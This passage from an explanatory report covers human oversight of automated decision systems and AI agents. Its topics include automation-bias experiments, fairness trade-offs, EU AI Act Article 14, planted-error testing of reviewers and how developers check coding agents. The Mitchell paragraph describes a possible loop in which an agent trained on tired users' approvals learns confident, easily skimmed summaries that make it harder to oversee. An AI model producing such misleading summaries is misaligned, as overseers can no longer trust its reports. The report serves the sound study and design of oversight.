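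In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI programmed to be fair or one that discriminated. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, but participants' own biases still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override.

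Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose among job candidates for 16 occupations. The researchers matched the quality of the CVs and used names and memberships to suggest the candidates' race. They also simulated an AI and set how strongly it favoured one race. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

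These people showed no racial preference when they chose on their own, but automation bias gave them one. However, the study used equally qualified candidates, so agreeing with any single recommendation was reasonable, and participants who had no other way to choose might have used the AI as a tie-breaker. In a real vacancy with clearly better and worse applicants, people would have more reason to disagree with it.

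Some participants took an *implicit association test*, which measures how quickly people connect race with status, before they read the CVs. They were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes. The effect of this brief exercise was modest, and the experiment does not show whether recruiters would still behave differently months later.

### Unfair marks and the AI label

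Advice can be unfair to a group, as in hiring, or to one person, by misjudging their work. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people correct the second kind of mistake less readily when they think it came from an AI. Education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate mark, which the researchers labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. Some participants saw a mark that was too harsh, and others saw one that was too lenient. Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 working teachers in Greece took part, and that in one harsh case, work worth eight marks was given five.

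The study measured the *grading fairness gap*, the distance between the teacher's revised mark and the objective one. If a teacher raises the five to a seven, the gap is one mark. When the original mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if the mark was labelled as an AI's. So if teachers left a student one mark short on average when the label said a person had done the marking, they would have left the same student 1.22 marks short when it said an AI had. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically detectable difference.

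Teachers saw the same wrong mark under both labels, but they deferred more to the AI when the mark was too harsh. This is evidence against the objection that wrong advice misleads people equally whatever its source. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the difference to teachers crediting the AI with more ability and responsibility when it was harsh. Teachers did not defer more to the AI when its mark was too generous.

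Despite its name, the grading fairness gap does not measure inequality between groups of students. It would be the same if the AI marked everyone too harshly. Group inequality would arise if the AI marked some groups more harshly than others and teachers left more of those errors in place. A separate trial, registered by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) in *Teacher Biases and AI*, is designed to measure this more directly by randomly assigning students' names to identical work and comparing the marks.

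### Why one case rarely reveals discrimination

A system can be biased even when none of its individual decisions looks wrong. In the hiring experiment, a recruiter who saw the AI recommend a well-qualified white candidate over an equally qualified Black one had no reason to object, because the bias was visible only in how often the AI made that choice. This may also be why the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often.

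People who review their own overrides have the same difficulty. In the example with groups A and B, an official who handles 20 recommended releases from each group would reverse about one in group A and three in group B. A difference this small could easily be chance, and the official probably remembers a reason for each decision.

An auditor would need about 140 recommended releases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between reversal rates of 5% and 15%, at the usual 5% significance level. Since the software recommends release for 70% of people, this requires about 200 cases per group. An auditor who knew only the final release rates, 66.5% and 59.5%, would need about 750 per group. An organisation that records the software's recommendations as well as the final decisions can therefore detect unequal overrides with far fewer cases, and can tell whether a gap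 comes from the software or from its staff.

Software can help with individual cases too. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) imagine a university employee who oversees a system that scores applicants for a doctoral programme. Checking each score for unfairness by hand would be tedious and error-prone, so they propose a monitor that tests the system as it runs. It uses a rule for *individual fairness*, under which similar applicants must receive similar scores:

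*difference in score* ≤ *f*(*difference between applicants*)

The function *f* sets how much two applicants' scores may differ for a given difference in grades, test results and so on. For a real applicant, the monitor searches for similar hypothetical applicants whose scores would differ from the real applicant's by more than *f* allows. If it finds one, it alerts the employee, who could not make this comparison from the application alone.

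This monitor cannot replace a check of the totals. The imagined system uses the ranking of the applicant's last institution as an input. If it gives this ranking a lot of weight, it could score similar applicants alike and still reject most members of a group that rarely attends highly ranked institutions. Totals can also hide unfairness. If one official is harsh to group A and another is equally harsh to group B, the overall rates may match even though both groups have cause for complaint. An auditor would have to break the totals down by official to find this, and each official may have too few cases for a reliable comparison. In Kentucky, by contrast, most of the racial gap came from differences between judges, so an auditor who examined each judge separately would have missed most of it.

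### When definitions of fairness conflict

An unequal total needs an explanation, but whether it is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. Three common requirements are that groups have equal release rates, that a given score means the same risk in every group, and that people who would not offend are equally likely to avoid detention whatever their group. If groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic system can satisfy all three requirements.

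Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people in group A would reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. Software flags some of each as high-risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged people who would reoffend | 240 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Share of all future reoffenders flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Flagged people who would not reoffend | 160 | 80 |
| Share of all non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 27% (160 of 600) | 10% (80 of 800) |

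A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the software flags the same share of future reoffenders in each. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

Officials could try to equalise the rates of wrongful flags by releasing some of the flagged people in group A. If they have no further information and choose at random, they must release 250 of the 400 to bring group A's rate down to 10%. About 150 of those released would reoffend, and the share of group A's reoffenders who remain flagged would fall from 60% to 22.5%. Officials who can tell which flags are wrong would release far fewer people who would reoffend. Discretion therefore helps fairness more, as it does accuracy, when the person has information the machine lacks.

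The reoffending rates may be unreliable because, as Stevenson and Doleac point out, criminal records can reflect unequal policing and prosecution as much as actual crime. If the police arrest members of group A more readily for the same conduct, part of the recorded difference in reoffending comes from the difference in arrests, not in behavior, and a score that looks equally accurate for both groups overstates group A's risk.

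Overriding an automated system can be fair by one definition and unfair by another. The Allegheny workers reduced the difference in investigation rates between Black and white children, which is fairer if the goal is equal rates. Virginia's judges were more lenient to young defendants than to older ones with the same score. This breaks a rule of equal treatment for equal risk, but it is fair if young people are less to blame for what they do.

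## Designing and testing an oversight role

An organisation that relies on a person to correct a machine has to design the job so that the person can make corrections, and then test whether they do. European law will soon regulate the design of these jobs for many AI systems, but offers little guidance on testing them.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk category includes software that ranks job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do this must be able to:

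- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The Article requires each ability only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so the details will differ from system to system.

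Sterz and colleagues criticise the list as uneven. A stop button is a specific requirement, while "properly understand" is vague. The list includes automation bias but leaves out exhaustion and poor motivation, and it covers the system's output but not its input. If the software never received a claimant's latest medical report, an official who doesn't know this could interpret the output correctly and still miss the error. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice.

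The Article sets no minimum catch rate. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), defining a clear standard for effective oversight remains a challenge, and testing for compliance is likely to be complex.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker would accept 20% of false matches and reject 10% of true ones. If they err independently, both accept only 4% of false matches, but at least one rejects 19% of true ones. If the same high match score sways both checkers, the second check adds much less protection. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, although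 a false match can be especially harmful in these areas.

Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone it, citing delays to technical standards and to national arrangements for assessing systems. The Article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and public benefits, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. The amendment also softened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff's understanding of AI was sufficient, and must now take measures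 to support it.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green argued that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents and concluded that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people do poorly. A government can then defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who reviews its decisions.

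Suppose software wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 valid benefit claims, and an official who reviews every refusal catches 10% of the errors. The official corrects five refusals. The other 45 people are still denied their benefits, even though the government can truthfully say the system has a human in the loop.

Green wants to put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for that decision and show evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The agency's proposal would then need democratic review and approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a move from human to institutional oversight. Gathering the evidence could delay a useful system, which is a drawback if the existing process is slow or full of mistakes.

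Oversight can serve purposes other than catching errors. It can make decisions *contestable*, meaning that a claimant can put their case to someone with the power to change the result. It can also provide accountability by requiring an official to explain the decision and answer for it. Crootof and colleagues treat such purposes as legitimate reasons to involve a person.

This argument strongly supports having an appeals officer who hears the claimant and can reverse the refusal, but only weakly supports having a reviewer who approves refusals all day without meeting anyone. It also doesn't support an agency's claim that the reviewer protects against error. Green's demand for evidence therefore still applies whenever safety or accuracy is the stated reason for the role.

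### The moral crumple zone

Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared some operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a complex system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the company behind it. Air France 447 was one of her examples.

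The Tempe crash partly fits the description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was responsible for watching a video instead of the road, but not for Uber's staffing, the disabled emergency braking or the late alert.

Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight that can be used to identify such jobs. In their account, three of these (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) are also conditions for moral responsibility, so a person who lacks any of them cannot oversee the system effectively and cannot fairly be blamed when it fails. The fourth, fitting intentions, distinguishes an effective overseer from someone who is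 responsible but does not try to prevent harm.

### The four conditions in one job

Imagine a benefits officer who reviews software's recommendations to stop disability payments.

| Condition | What the officer needs | What could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority to keep a payment going | The software sends the letter before she has decided |
| Epistemic access | The claimant's file, and the records the software used | A screen that shows only a risk score |
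| Self-control | Enough time and rest to concentrate | A caseload too large for careful checks |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to prevent wrongful decisions | A target for the amount of money saved |

Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report after each override may accept outputs they believe are wrong to avoid the paperwork. Asking for a short reason for every decision, including approvals, would remove this incentive. When the job is dull, some people override outputs just to feel needed, which raises the wrongful override rate.

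An officer who both uses the software and oversees it may have conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who has to find the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. If the recruiter can correct it only by interviewing people who look less suitable on paper, they can't do both duties well.

A designer can use the four conditions to find gaps, but the conditions are matters of degree and do not specify how much time or information the officer needs.

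### Three layers of oversight

Even a well-equipped officer sees one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight:

- In *real-time oversight*, a person corrects or stops individual outputs. This is the benefits officer's job.
- In *systemic oversight*, developers or analysts study many cases and change the system or the way people use it. They might discover that the software has become less accurate since a change in the benefit rules.
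- In *compliance oversight*, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, this could be a compliance officer who uses patients' reports to require the retraining of a model.

The layers relieve the officer of work she could not do well. Most participants in the heart-sound study did not report that the AI had become less reliable, but an analyst comparing its answers with confirmed diagnoses would have found the decline much more easily. Monitoring group totals also belongs to the systemic layer, because individual decisions rarely reveal discrimination.

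Information has to pass between the layers. If the officer corrects the same fault every week and nobody tells the developers, the fault will keep recurring and she will eventually miss it.

### Planting known errors

Airports can directly measure whether screeners notice threats by using *threat image projection*. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records whether they caught it.

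A benefits office could similarly mix cases with known wrong recommendations into the officer's normal work. The share she corrects estimates her catch rate, *c*. The test also needs cases with recommendations known to be right, because an officer who rejected everything would score perfectly on a test that contained only errors. The share of these cases that she changes to a wrong decision estimates her wrongful override rate, *w*.

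The number of test cases depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For an expected rate *p* and a margin of error *E*, the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

If reviewers are expected to catch 80% of errors, estimating their catch rate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 61 planted errors (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01).

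| What the office measures | Expected rate | Margin | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 10 points | 61 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 5 points | 246 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 10 points | 96 |
| Wrongful override rate | 5% | 2 points | 456 |

Suppose the office finds a catch rate of 80% and a wrongful override rate of 5%, with the margins in the first and last rows. If both estimates are too favourable by their full margins, the true ratio *c*/*w* is 70/7, or 10. That is still above 9, the ratio a reviewer must exceed to improve on a 90% accurate machine. For a 95% accurate machine she must exceed 19, and the office would not know whether she does, because the true ratio could be anywhere from 10 to 30.

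If the officer reviews 30 cases a day and one in 100 contains a planted error, she will need about 200 working days to see 61 planted errors. Ten officers would together see that many in about 20 days, but the result would measure the team's overall performance. Each officer would have seen only about six planted errors. Someone who catches 80% of errors in the long run has about a one in three chance of missing at least two out of six, so the office should not discipline anyone based on their individual result.

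### What planted errors miss

Testers can plant only the errors they think of. If they choose obvious ones, the measured catch rate will be too high. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who checked an AI agent's code often missed defects that the supplied tests did not reveal. A benefits office could make its test more realistic by reusing mistakes found on appeal, with the personal details changed. The test would still omit the kinds of mistake that nobody has discovered.

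People catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so a short test that plants errors in a tenth of the cases to get a quick result could greatly overestimate officers' normal catch rate. Keeping some planted errors in the work permanently, as airports do, avoids part of this problem. It may also keep people more alert, but with more false alarms.

To keep planted errors from taking effect, the office's software must hold back every test case, so that no letter goes out even if the officer approves it. This is harder in a hospital, where a doctor may act on a result as soon as it appears.

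The test is also a poor measure of unequal treatment unless the office designs it for that purpose. The office could plant the same wrong recommendation under names that suggest different ethnic groups and compare the catch rates. It would need far more than 61 cases to detect a moderate difference.

Rechecking a random sample of real approvals fills some of these gaps, since it can uncover errors that no tester imagined. But if one recommendation in 100 is wrong, an office would have to recheck about 6,100 recommendations to find 61 errors, and the people who recheck them would have to be more reliable than the officer. The two methods work best together, and high approval rates cannot replace either, because a careful reviewer and an inattentive one can both approve nearly everything.

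### How developers oversee AI agents

Many software developers now oversee AI agents without a formal oversight role. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 of them in mid-2025 and found that they did much of this oversight before the agent began work. Some listed things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. The developers also divided large tasks into pieces they could test separately and worked out a plan with the agent, sometimes writing the most important lines of code themselves.

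They rarely watched an agent while it ran. Two said that correcting an agent midway was inefficient and unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, improve the instructions and start again. They focused mostly on planning the work and reviewing the result, which is closer to supervisory control than to passive monitoring.

During review, developers took several shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or glanced over its summary of the changes. Some relied on the agent's judgement when they were unfamiliar with a programming library, which is when they were least able to notice a mistake. One gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Shi and colleagues found that AI models tend to fail on the same items, so such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

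When a developer asked an agent to fix one fault, they had to review the code again in case the agent had changed something else. How closely developers reviewed code depended on the stakes. One developer approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent work freely on prototypes.

These are developers' own descriptions. Most of the tasks they delegated were small, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect is why watching the agent seemed unnecessary. Longer tasks give an agent more time to make mistakes before anyone checks its work.

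### Keeping the overseer capable

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the agent harder to oversee. This is plausible, but their article is a position paper and does not demonstrate the loop in a working system.

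Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the workplace. Developers could make users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or require an explicit check before an action with serious consequences. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant errors, called *canaries*, and give staff who miss one a break, a different task or more training.

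Experiments support breaks and short periods of manual work more strongly than recording one's own answer before seeing the AI's. It remains unclear whether regular work without AI preserves skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures, so an organisation that adopts them should test the combination in its own workplace.

Measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. A manager could use the results to rank staff, who might then concentrate on spotting test cases instead of real errors. Staff would be less tempted to do this if the manager used missed errors only to decide on rest and training, but they would have to trust the manager to keep that promise.

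Mitchell and colleagues also want an overseer who does not benefit when the AI's output is approved. This could conflict with the advantages of skilled collaboration, since a person who takes no part in the work loses track of it. Airlines avoid the conflict by having pilots swap roles. A benefits office could similarly have officers decide cases themselves on some days and review colleagues' cases on others.

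### Limiting the workload

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had people with expertise in psychology or computer science try out an overseer's job. In four workshops, small groups had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks. They also wanted a clear description of their responsibilities, information about how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers. The workshops explored how to make the job better for overseers, so the results cannot show which approach catches the most errors.

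A designer can calculate a workload limit from the time a proper check takes. If the benefits officer needs 12 minutes per case and has six hours a day to review them, she can check 30 cases a day. If the office sends her 90, she has four minutes for each and cannot check them all properly. The office can hire more officers, slow the software down, or decide openly which cases will go without a full check.

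*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action an AI agent takes. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. An agent might read files freely but need approval before deleting a database. Organisations may relax the approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Reliability should be judged from independently checked results rather than from past approvals, because an agent could otherwise be given more freedom on the strength of actions that users approved without reading.

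### Authority to stop the system

A stop procedure has to leave the system in a safe state, and what is safe depends on the task. A factory robot is usually safe when it stands still, but benefits software is not safe if stopping it also stops everyone's payments. A better procedure would continue existing payments and send new decisions to staff. This works only if the office still has enough people who can make those decisions without the software.

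The overseer also needs permission to stop the system before she is certain that something is wrong. Let *q* be the probability of a serious fault, *H* the harm from letting a faulty system continue, and *D* the cost of a needless stop. She should stop it if

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*D*

If *H* is 20 times *D*, stopping is worthwhile once *q* exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. At that threshold, about 20 of every 21 justified stops will turn out to be unnecessary, so a manager who reprimands people for unnecessary stops will teach them to wait too long.

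An organisation can test this authority with a drill. It could make a copy of the system start refusing every claim from one district, then record how long someone takes to notice, whether they know how to stop it, and whether they ask a manager for permission first.
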